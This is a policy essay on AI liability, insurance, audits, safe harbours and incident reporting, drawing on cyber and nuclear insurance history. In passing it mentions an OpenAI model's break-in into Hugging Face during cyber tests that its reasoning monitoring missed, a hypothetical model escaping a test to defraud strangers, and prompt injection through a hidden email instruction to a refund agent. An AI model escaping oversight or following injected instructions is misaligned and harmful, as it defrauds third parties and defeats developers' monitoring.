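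Trout concludes from past catastrophes that insurers do reasonably well with risks they have recognised, even very uncertain ones, but badly with those they haven't thought of. This is his reply to the objection that nobody can price a disaster that has never happened. Life insurers, which include epidemics in their calculations, came through COVID-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses against interruptions lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, they excluded it or raised their prices steeply, and the cost of a given amount of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout therefore proposes that insurers regularly work through scenarios for AI disasters.

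Trout argues that even when insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, premiums based on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems still make rapid expansion more expensive. That would help if competition leads companies to deploy too much, too fast. But such premiums give a company no reason to test a given agent more thoroughly or narrow its permissions, since neither would lower the premium.

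### A mutual or a mandate

Left to themselves, insurers are unlikely to sell much cover for AI catastrophes. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Typical cyber policies cost 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects no insurer to sell policies much above $500 million.

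Trout therefore favours a mutual, an insurance company that its policyholders own. The AI developers would insure one another, pay premiums according to their own risk, and elect the board. Any savings from fewer accidents would go back to the members, so the mutual would have a direct reason to fund safety research. Members also know the technology better than an outside insurer does, and they would have reason to care about a competitor's recklessness because they would help pay for the resulting losses. Trout reports that scholars generally find mutuals better than investor-owned insurers at preventing losses, and that most of the well-known successes of insurers as quasi-regulators involve mutuals.

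If the developers won't form a mutual, Trout would have the government require them to buy cover. His mandate would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophes. Each company would need cover of around $2 billion or more from an insurer with a high financial rating, and the policy would have to include biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. If the annual premium were 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which he thinks the major developers can afford. If no one would sell it, the government could make insurers form a joint underwriting association, a pool in which they share a risk that none of them wants alone. In the 2025 paper, the mandate and the threat of a pool are meant to push developers towards a mutual. Trout is more cautious in the 2026 article, where the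 government would first only endorse a mutual and would turn to compulsion only if that failed.

The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are wholly owned insurance companies that insure only their owner. Alphabet and Microsoft already have them. A captive formally satisfies a legal requirement to insure, but the premium stays within the same corporate group, and the captive's managers answer to the company they would have to discipline. Trout expects the largest developers to use captives if the law allows it, while smaller competitors struggle to find cover.

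He contrasts this with a broad mandate that would require many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. He thinks this would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over thousands of policies, exclude catastrophes where they could, and set prices from past claims. But the broad mandate would reach the vendors and deployers who decide what an ordinary agent may do. The narrow mandate would directly affect only the model developers' own testing and containment, and any effect on permissions elsewhere would be indirect.

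The narrow version also has problems. Trout wants a single specialised insurer so that it captures all the benefit of its research, but that insurer may struggle to refuse cover to anyone. A pool that the government created to make cover available can't easily turn a developer away, and Trout notes that competition law would stop a mutual from excluding companies arbitrarily. The mutual would need published safety standards as grounds for refusal, and the members who helped write them would be close competitors. Trout also warns that where companies are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer might want the usual standard of care to stay low, because a higher standard would make more of its policyholders liable. He would therefore combine the insurance mandate with strict liability.

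Above some level of damage, only governments can pay. American law has several kinds of government backstop, which are public promises to cover losses that private insurers won't. Some, including the terrorism programme that followed the 2001 attacks, brought insurers back into a market they had left. But governments find it hard to charge for the risk. The terrorism programme collects essentially flat rates, and only after an attack, and Trout cites evidence that it has made insurers less careful. For AI catastrophes, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, suggests that a developers' mutual might work alongside government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster occurs.

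### The nuclear precedent

Most of the case for insurers as private safety inspectors is modeled on nuclear power. Utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required insurance, concentrated liability on the plant operators and promised government money for losses above the insured amount. Insurers then formed the pool that became American Nuclear Insurers.

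According to Trout, nuclear insurers priced the risk remarkably well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious incident, meaning damage to a reactor's core, in every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's main safety study, published in 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' figure had been closer to the truth.

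This is probably the best evidence that insurers can judge a rare catastrophe with very little data, but it's weaker than it looks. Premiums also have to cover overheads and profit, and insurers usually charge extra for uncertainty, so a calculation based on premiums may overstate the risk they saw. In addition, the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979, between the official estimate and the 1981 study. Trout says that the pricing was already accurate in the 1970s, but if the study used premiums from after the accident, the insurers had information that the government's experts lacked.

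Accurate prices also didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, which happened when the pool was already insuring the plants' operators. The operators created a stricter system afterwards. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which now requires membership of the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers, but the industry could equally have reformed because it had just had a serious accident. A federal regulator that could take away a plant's licence was involved throughout, so it's hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety was due to insurers.

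The comparison with nuclear operators is imperfect because AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, whereas most American utilities of that period had local monopolies and lost little by sharing safety information. An AI catastrophe is also less well defined than damage to a reactor core, and the pool's coverage limits always protected nuclear insurers from the largest losses. Adjusted for inflation, those limits are not much higher today than in 1957.

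Trout points out that testers can attack a live AI system quite cheaply, so insurers needn't wait for accidents to get data, whereas nobody can melt down a working nuclear reactor as a test. But the results go out of date quickly. A reactor stays much the same over a year, while an agent vendor may change the underlying model several times and connect it to new tools. Trout accepts that insurers would have to keep testing and adjusting their prices as fast as the technology changes.

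## The case that insurers will reduce legal exposure rather than accidents

A liability insurer pays what its customer legally owes, which can be much less than the harm the customer did. It can therefore save money by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win their claims. Suppose the refund vendor again exposes shoppers' bank details to thieves, but now has a policy that covers the whole loss. If the victims always win, the insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year. Buying the $60,000 evaluation would cut that by $75,000, leaving the insurer $15,000 ahead. Spending $40,000 a year on lawyers who halve the victims' chance of winning would cut it by $100,000, leaving the insurer $60,000 ahead, though the thieves would steal as much as before. Once the insurer had hired the lawyers, the evaluation would save it only $37,500, less than the evaluation's price.

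Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, think cyber insurance went roughly this way and AI insurance will follow. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they argue that insurers will set premiums by a company's size and industry. That may keep insurers solvent, but AI companies will learn that making their systems safer doesn't lower their premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff mean this as an objection to liability too, because companies facing new liability will buy insurance against it.

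Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, the critics of deductibles mentioned earlier, make a more general argument that supports this one. They think most of what insurers do about risk only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself encourages, so they doubt that insurance often has what Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

### The hopes for cyber insurance

In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell people when their personal information had been breached. Those people began to sue, and insurers began selling cover for the legal costs. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put a breached company's average legal bill at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. Insurers later expanded these policies to cover other attacks, such as ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

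In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and insurers hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security controls worked, offer discounts to companies that used them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could. Trout has similar hopes for AI insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the cyber insurance market grew but the rest of the plan failed. They give four reasons, most clearly in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

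Cyber insurers had too little data. Companies mostly didn't have to report incidents other than breaches of personal information, and they kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also kept changing their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI incidents to be at least as hard to count. For example, a company that suffers a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI to write the malicious software.

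Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires in which companies reported whether they used encryption or multi-factor authentication, but the answers couldn't show how well those measures were set up. A company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication and still have old accounts that needed only a password. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, which, like the refund vendor's flat premium, gave customers little reason to reduce their risk.

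Insurers could have assessed risk better, but customers and brokers disliked intrusive assessments, and an insurer that insisted on them risked losing business to one that didn't. A paper quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* describes this competition as a race to the bottom in risk assessment and suggests minimum standards. Some insurers even copied their competitors' prices or guessed, according to earlier research cited in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021).

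The third reason is that insurers didn't know which safeguards to demand. Many required firewalls and encryption without good evidence of how much each one helped. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI systems. To use this as evidence for narrower permissions, an insurer would also need to know how many of the other companies lacked access controls. If nearly all of them did, the 97% figure is little evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

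Finally, many customers could have losses at once. An insurer can spread the risk of hurricanes by selling policies in different regions, but companies everywhere use Windows and Amazon's cloud services, and a serious flaw in either could cause a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims. Cyber insurers responded with high deductibles, strict limits, and exclusions for events such as attacks by foreign states. AI companies depend on a similarly small number of models.

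### What lawyers keep out of the record

Insurers are partly responsible for the shortage of evidence about safeguards. Woods and Böhme interviewed 29 people who work on cyber insurance claims and collected 480 listings of approved service firms from the websites of 24 insurers. They used this material to write 12 general statements about the market, invited practitioners to contradict them in an online workshop, and dropped one that participants said was wrong.

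Woods and Böhme found that insurers closely control what happens after a cyberattack. The victim calls a hotline, which in the United States is usually run by a law firm, and the firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. Insurers typically get a 30% discount on the investigators' fees. This arrangement probably helps small companies that had no plan for an attack. But Woods and Böhme saw little evidence that insurance rewards companies for taking precautions beforehand. It may improve security afterwards, since three participants in their study said that more than half of victims bought a security product the investigators had introduced.

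*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz, 2023) extended the project to 69 interviews, 28 of them with lawyers. It reports that most of the lawyers who direct investigations of cyberattacks discourage formal reports or written advice on how to fix the problem, because someone suing the victim might obtain the report and argue that the company could easily have prevented the attack. One lawyer used to have a report written about 75% of the time, but went without one at least 75% of the time after a court ruling about a report on a breach at the bank Capital One. An investigator described a long argument over whether a report could state that a server was vulnerable.

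Insurers mostly accept this because it lowers what they may have to pay. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. A minority of the people who price the policies objected strongly, saying that without the reports insurers couldn't learn which controls work. Woods and colleagues point out that few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits, so insurers could ask for written findings in minor cases at little legal risk.

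This is the best evidence that insurers put legal defence ahead of prevention, but Schwarcz and Wolff helped to produce it, so it doesn't independently confirm their view. It also records what practitioners say they do and doesn't measure whether victims suffered more attacks as a result. Most of the lawyers thought companies were just as likely to follow spoken advice as written advice, although a sizeable minority disagreed.

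The interviews also covered tests that companies run before any attack. Most lawyers tried to keep the results confidential, usually by making superficial changes to contracts and reports. But when one client did terribly in a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, the lawyer told the testers to leave their report as a draft. A vendor's lawyer could easily do the same with a bad agent evaluation. The case gives some support to the worry that liability discourages companies from writing down what they know, though the lawyers described such cases as rare.

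### Whether controls work, and whether insurance spreads them

Whether insurers promote security controls matters little unless the controls work. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues. The paper uses a mandatory Israeli government survey that asked companies which of 20 controls they used and whether they had dealt with a cyber incident in the past 12 months. A simple comparison of these companies is misleading. Those with more controls report more incidents, because many companies buy security after an attack and the companies most attractive to attackers buy more of it.

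To get round this, the economists needed something that affected how many controls a company had but didn't otherwise affect its chance of an incident. They used whether the company said it had fully implemented the government's 2017 security guidance, which came out well before the incidents in the survey. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guidance, 384 said they had fully implemented it. This method, called instrumental variables, reversed the result. Among large companies with high revenue, online sales and cloud services, having all six of the most basic controls lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six include two-factor authentication, prompt software updates and tools that detect malicious software.

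The true effect could be smaller. A company that carries out more than 140 pages of government guidance is probably careful in ways the survey didn't ask about, which may explain some of the reduction. "Incident" also includes attempted attacks the company had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported any harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about the size of the losses that insurers pay for. Gandal and colleagues also draw no conclusions about individual controls. Their result suggests that more controls are better but doesn't show which ones to require, so it only partly helps with the insurers' third problem.

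*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with one of similar size in the same industry that hadn't reported an attack. It then compared how the two groups' security products changed between 2018 and 2022. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected both groups.

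The groups looked almost identical in 2018, but by 2022 the attacked organisations had gone from covering an average of 1.9 of 12 categories of security product to 4.3, while the others had gone from 2.0 to 3.6. In the four categories that the researchers consider most important, which include firewalls and identity management, the attacked group rose from 1.3 to 1.9 and the other group stayed at about 1.4. The total number of products also grew faster among the attacked organisations, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. An attack therefore seems to lead a company to fill gaps in its defences, though the data don't show whether the attacked organisations set up the new products properly or suffered fewer attacks afterwards.

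Neither study measures the effect of insurance. Gandal and colleagues compare companies with more and fewer controls, and Hajizada and colleagues compare companies that did and didn't suffer attacks. Some of the attacked organisations may have bought security products because an insurer insisted, but others may have done so because the attack alarmed their managers. To isolate the insurer's effect, one could compare similar companies before and after only some of their insurers began to require a control.

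*Economics of incident response panels in cyber insurance*, by Arce, Woods and Bohme, reports that empirical research has found that cyber insurance doesn't improve security before a breach. That supports Schwarcz and Wolff, but the finding may be out of date if insurers have changed as much as Trout believes.

In theory, insurance could even make security worse. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams, 2017) models companies that decide how much to spend on defence and criminals who decide whether to attack. In the model, when companies can buy insurance, they spend less on defence in total, attacks become more profitable, and more criminals join in. A monopoly insurer might even prefer weak security, because frightened customers will pay more for cover. The model assumes everyone is fully informed, and the monopoly result depends on attackers reacting quickly,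 so it is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. Insurance can also encourage crime more directly, according to *The Dark Side of Insurance*, because ransoms paid by insurers help criminals fund further attacks.

### Scanning and required controls

Trout replies that Schwarcz and Wolff describe an industry that has since improved. The continuous scanning described earlier could find the old account without multi-factor authentication that a questionnaire misses. This scanning relies partly on agreements with cloud providers, which already hold much of the information. Trout also says insurers now agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Similar controls are among the six basic ones in the Israeli study, so it's reasonable to expect these requirements to prevent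 some attacks.

It is less clear why insurers changed. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Team Cymru's interview *Coalition's Daniel Woods on the attorney-client privilege tactic shaping every IR investigation* puts more weight on later losses. Woods, who co-wrote the interview studies and now works for the cyber insurer Coalition, says the industry paid out about 10% of its premiums in claims in the late 1990s. When ransomware took off, some insurers reportedly paid out more than 130%.

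An insurer that pays out 10 cents of every dollar it collects has little reason to annoy customers with inspections, but one that pays out $1.30 has to raise prices, demand better security or leave the market. The losses seem a better explanation for the change than gradual learning, though insurers may not have known what to demand without some of the knowledge they had built up. This fits Trout's view that insurers work hardest on the risks that could hurt them most, but it weakens the case that AI insurers will prevent the first wave of losses. Insurers had sold separate cyber policies since about 2000, so the change took roughly two decades.

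Insurers also weren't the only ones pushing for better security. Wolff's later Tufts Now article, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), notes that regulators became more active after a cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline. In the ransomware study, organisations that hadn't reported attacks also added security products between 2018 and 2022. A company that turned on multi-factor authentication in those years may have done so because of its insurer, or it may have done so anyway.

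Wolff is somewhat more hopeful in that article than in her work with Schwarcz. She writes that insurers became better at recommending safeguards as cyber incidents increased and data improved. She also writes that disclosure rules could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage. She still thinks AI risk will be harder for insurers than cyber risk, and she is unsure that they will want to take it on.

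Trout also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, which he takes as evidence that insurers can price a group of companies well enough with crude measures. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, call it a thriving business worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone, and they expect AI insurance to develop similarly. Schwarcz and Wolff can accept all of this, because an insurer makes money if its premiums cover its claims, whether or not there are fewer accidents. Abraham himself doubts that insurers make good regulators but expects them to sell plenty of AI insurance.

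### How far the comparison fits agents

Trout argued that insurers can test agents cheaply before any losses occur, which should make the shortage of data less of a problem, at least where agents fail by accident. Schwarcz and Wolff grant that accidental failures should in theory be easier to predict than attacks, and that a few insurers have sold narrow guarantees of AI performance for years. They think AI changes so quickly that most of this advantage is lost, though insurers could repeat the tests for each new model.

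Such tests are less useful against attackers, because testers can only try the attacks they think of. Cyber insurers similarly failed to foresee the rise in ransomware. For prompt injection and other attacks, the data problem remains mostly as Schwarcz and Wolff describe it. It is also easier to test how often an agent fails than how much each failure will cost. The same mistake by a refund agent might send one shopper an extra $40 or, at a company that gave the agent more access, delete every order.

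Insurers also may not test agents even if testing is cheap. Cyber insurers could have asked for penetration tests, but most sent questionnaires because customers preferred them. AI insurers may face the same pressure, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most of them have the necessary experts. Unlike those cyber insurance customers, an agent vendor may want a serious evaluation to show to a cautious customer, such as a hospital. But if the hospital can't tell a demanding evaluation from an easy one, the vendor will probably choose the insurer with the easier test.

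Uncertainty about safeguards is a bigger problem for agents than for ordinary computer systems. Cyber insurers have a list of basic controls that seem to work as a group, but nobody has done a comparable study of red teaming, approval steps or defences against prompt injection across hundreds of companies that use agents. Some precautions need little evidence, such as keeping an agent that is still in development away from live data. But an insurer has almost no evidence for deciding whether a further $60,000 of testing is worth a discount. It may instead require whatever looks responsible in court, which is what Schwarcz and Wolff mean by "symbolic safeguards".

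Correlated losses are probably at least as serious a problem for AI agents as for cyber risks. If many vendors build on the same model, a single attack that gets past its safeguards could work against all of them, and a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. Insurers can respond by limiting how much cover they sell, as they did for cyber risks.

For the largest developers, such limits would weaken the objection to liability. If they can't buy enough insurance, they have to pay most of a large judgment themselves, so insurance with crude premiums can't shield them from the cost. Tufts Now cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require, and says that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that companies without cover for a catastrophe may simply ignore the risk.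 That may be true, but it's a problem with the companies' judgment rather than with insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff's argument is strongest for the many smaller vendors and deployers that can insure most of what they might owe.

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the lawyers. He says the only real remedy is for governments to require more disclosure and assign liability more clearly, and both sides welcome California's 2025 reporting law for large AI developers. They disagree about the effect of breach notification laws. Trout thinks these laws made incidents harder to hide, so insurers and their customers put more effort into preventing harm. In Schwarcz and Wolff's history, the same laws led to the lawsuits that made companies want lawyers. Both accounts could be right, because a company can report a breach without writing down why it happened. A rule for agents that required companies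 to report only whether an incident had occurred would also let them leave the cause unrecorded.

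## The case for audits and reporting rules, with or without legal protection

Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all want AI companies to disclose more about their failures. A legislature can require this, and can also require audits, in which outsiders check a company's safety practices. Neither rule depends on anyone winning a lawsuit. Illinois has taken this route. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary alternative in which companies that pass a private audit would get a safe harbour, which is legal protection for meeting a stated standard. Ball is a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored a similar bill in California.

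### Laws that require reports and audits

California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle certain serious risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. New York has a similar law.

Illinois added an audit requirement through SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a frontier developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance annually. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the audit duty's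 start date. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three states' rules to work as a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

A rule like this applies even if nobody could trace an accident to an agent, or if the developer couldn't pay for the damage. Weil objected to safety rules on the grounds that regulators don't know which precautions work. Illinois partly avoids this problem by letting each developer write its own framework, but a developer can then promise little and comply easily. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning didn't cover the cyber tests. This gap would probably have counted as a failure only if OpenAI had promised such monitoring. A yearly audit would also have done little to stop staff from letting the test continue after an alert in June.

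In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger rules, with compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models and a power to block the release of those that fail, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Under the company's proposal, evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and publish their own view of the danger, so they could disagree with a developer even if it had followed its framework perfectly. But Amodei's tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, so they wouldn't address, for example, a hospital giving its scheduling agent too much access.

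### Ball's bargain

Ball proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that joined and passed would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models. It would lose that immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

Ball accepts that tort law has a large role in how people use AI, but he doesn't want judges and juries to write the first standards for developing it. Most cases end in dismissal or a settlement, so few produce precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. He cites estimates that victims get only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the American scheme for vaccine injuries. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left many vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day-care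 providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Similar uncertainty would presumably be hardest on small agent vendors, which can't put aside money for lawsuits the way Alphabet can.

Victims also have a reason to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, a Chinese start-up's agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a firm's use of Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed to the harm. The cost might then fall on a company that had no control over the agent's permissions.

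Ball compares AI models to telephones and electricity, since fraud victims can't sue the phone company. The comparison is only partly convincing, because he also says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for some tasks, including monitoring for illicit requests and resisting prompt injection. Weil could cite those responsibilities to argue that the developer should pay. Ball would rely on auditors to insist on these safeguards.

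In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball adds that liability alone does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Trout suspected something similar about Altman and Musk. If Ball and Trout are right, giving up some liability would do little to weaken deterrence against the largest risks.

Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse by others, so the developer stays liable for harm from its own use of a model. Ball thinks few people would dispute that OpenAI should be liable if one of its models escaped during a test and started defrauding strangers. So his proposal wouldn't have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. It also wouldn't protect a developer whose agent deleted a customer's database by mistake, because nobody misused the agent.

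Prompt injection is harder to classify. If a thief hides instructions in an email and the refund agent follows them, someone other than the user has misused the agent. Ball writes of "misuse by others" in one place and "user misuse" in another, so any statute would have to specify whether misuse by third parties counts.

He also offers weaker versions. The protection could stop at, for example, $500 million of property damage, or it could become a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

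### The safe harbour that California dropped

Fathom's bill, SB 813, was at first close to Ball's idea. In March 2025 it would have given civil immunity for harm from any AI model or application certified by a state-approved private body, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that by May a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care had replaced the immunity. Legislators later deleted the presumption too, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

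The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 dropped the safe harbour. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can tell the jury that it had an audit, but the victim can still win and has no presumption to overcome. The provision mentions only that an audit took place, not what it found, though a victim could presumably point to a bad result.

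The Act requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide, by January 2028, which auditors can call themselves independent verification organizations. It doesn't require any company to have an audit, so companies have little legal reason to hire these auditors. A June 2026 draft would have created a state commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond their legal duties. The signed Act has no such commission, and the agency mainly has to identify existing standards.

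### What a safe harbour rewards

Suppose the refund vendor faces a 4% yearly chance of a $5 million theft and can reduce it in two ways. The $60,000 evaluation lowers the chance by 1.5 percentage points. Restricting the agent to the records it needs for each refund costs $25,000 and lowers the chance by another percentage point. A vendor that pays for all the harm does both, because they reduce its expected loss by $75,000 and $50,000 respectively, which is more than each costs.

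In the same example, a safe harbour broader than Ball's could cover every such theft. To qualify, a vendor would have to run the evaluation, but the standard would include no rule on access to records. Passing the audit would remove the vendor's whole expected liability of $200,000. Restricting the agent's access would then save the vendor no money, so the vendor wouldn't do it.

The result is different for the two vendors that already had too little reason to be careful. The table shows what each vendor does and the remaining yearly chance of a theft.

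| Vendor | No safe harbour | Safe harbour for running the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $5 million | Evaluation and narrower access: 1.5% | Evaluation only: 2.5% |
| Has only $2 million | Neither: 4% | Evaluation only: 2.5% |
| Can pay, but believes the risk is a quarter of its true size | Neither: 4% | Neither: 4% |

The safe harbour makes the first vendor less careful and the second more careful. It doesn't change the behaviour of the overconfident vendor, which thinks the protection is worth only $50,000 and so won't pay $60,000 to get it. A voluntary scheme will tend to miss overconfident companies.

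All of this assumes that the evaluation works. A safe harbour with a bad standard can easily be worse than no law. If the standard instead required a $5,000 questionnaire that prevented nothing, all three vendors would fill it in, the chance of a theft would be 4% with each of them, and the shoppers couldn't recover anything from any of them.

An ordinary negligence rule has some of the same weakness, since a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. But the company has to guess what a court will consider reasonable, so it may take a little more care than it needs to. A published standard removes the guesswork and therefore the reason for that extra care. Under SB 813 as signed, an audited vendor could still lose in court, so it would keep some reason to restrict its agent's access.

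The bargain also needs a credible threat of lawsuits. Ball says software companies have mostly avoided tort liability so far, partly because their contracts disclaim it. He expects this to change for AI. If it doesn't, few companies will pay for an audit to get protection from claims that nobody brings. So Ball's proposal still depends partly on damages, something he dislikes about Weil's.

Standards can also go out of date. Ball notes that developers update models almost weekly, so he would have auditors examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally. He hopes that competing private bodies will develop new methods faster than a single regulator could. He also suggests that start-ups selling agents might have their own private body. For limiting permissions, this seems the most promising part of the plan, because a standard for agent vendors could specify what an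 agent may read, change and spend.

Anyone who wants insurers to act as inspectors has a further reason to oppose a broad safe harbour. A vendor that can't owe damages doesn't need liability insurance, so it would lose the insurer's inspections and discounts. It would instead get a yearly pass-or-fail result, a cruder incentive than a premium that falls with each improvement. The loss is smaller if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that premiums rarely work that way. It is also smaller under Ball's own plan, which leaves companies liable for accidents that don't involve misuse.

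Trout and colleagues share Ball's dislike of legal uncertainty, but they recommend instead that governments clarify liability and recognise good private standards in regulatory guidance or government purchasing rules. A vendor that met such a standard could win contracts without its victims giving up any rights.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants a safe harbour will look for an easy audit. To discourage this, Ball's proposal lets the commission revoke the licence of a private body it finds negligent, and every company that body certified then loses its protection. A company would therefore avoid an auditor known to be lenient with others. But Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it against a body that had certified most of the country's leading developers.

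California's SB 813 lets the audited company pay its auditor, provided the fee is reasonable and doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor who fails a client may still expect to lose next year's work.

From 2029, a companion law will allow only auditors on a state register to check whether an AI company's controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These auditors mustn't have a financial interest that could compromise their independence, or audit systems they helped design. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law forbids this only while the person is still working on the audit. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature and warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", Citizen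 Portal reports. The Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new rules, but Schwarcz and Wolff also see little agreement on what an AI safety standard should contain.

AB 1405 also requires a written report. The auditor must describe the deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, state what it couldn't examine, and keep the evidence for at least ten years. Woods and colleagues found that most lawyers want the opposite after a cyberattack. But the report goes to the company rather than to the public, and neither California law requires an audit, so a cautious lawyer can still advise the company not to commission one. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers.

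### Incident reports as evidence for insurers and courts

Trout and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, much as American rules already do for cyber incidents. They also recommend a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety. Victims can use a public report to learn whom to sue. Companies may be more candid in anonymous reports, which don't identify them and which a plaintiff's lawyer can't easily use. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers pool their data and encourage or require a structured investigation report before settling a major claim. These investigation reports would counter the lawyers' habit of leaving causes out of the record.

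Pooling reports matters because accidents are rare at any one company. If 1,000 vendors ran the $60,000 evaluation and 1,000 similar vendors didn't, about 25 in the first group and 40 in the second would suffer a theft in an average year. If the evaluation did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large about one year in 17. So a year of complete reports from all 2,000 vendors would give an insurer fairly good evidence that the evaluation works. An insurer with only 50 vendors in each group would expect one or two thefts in each and would learn almost nothing from the comparison.

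Incident reports also leave out companies that had no incident, which was the weakness of IBM's figure on access controls. Audits could fill this gap, because auditors examine companies whether or not anything has gone wrong. If auditors and incident investigators recorded permissions the same way, an insurer could compare losses at companies with and without an approval step. California's two audit laws don't require such records.

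Another problem is that the state laws require reports from frontier developers, but not from the vendor of a refund agent or the shop that uses it. The first reports will probably concern unusual incidents at a few very large companies. These reports will help with the catastrophic risks that Trout cares about most, but insurers won't learn much from them about how much access an ordinary agent should have.

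Ball's plan would benefit from the same data. He suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge the private bodies by results, such as how many incidents of injury or property damage involved models from the companies each body oversees. Someone would have to count those incidents, and a safe harbour would remove many of the lawsuits that might otherwise have revealed them.

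## Who pays today under law, contracts and insurance policies

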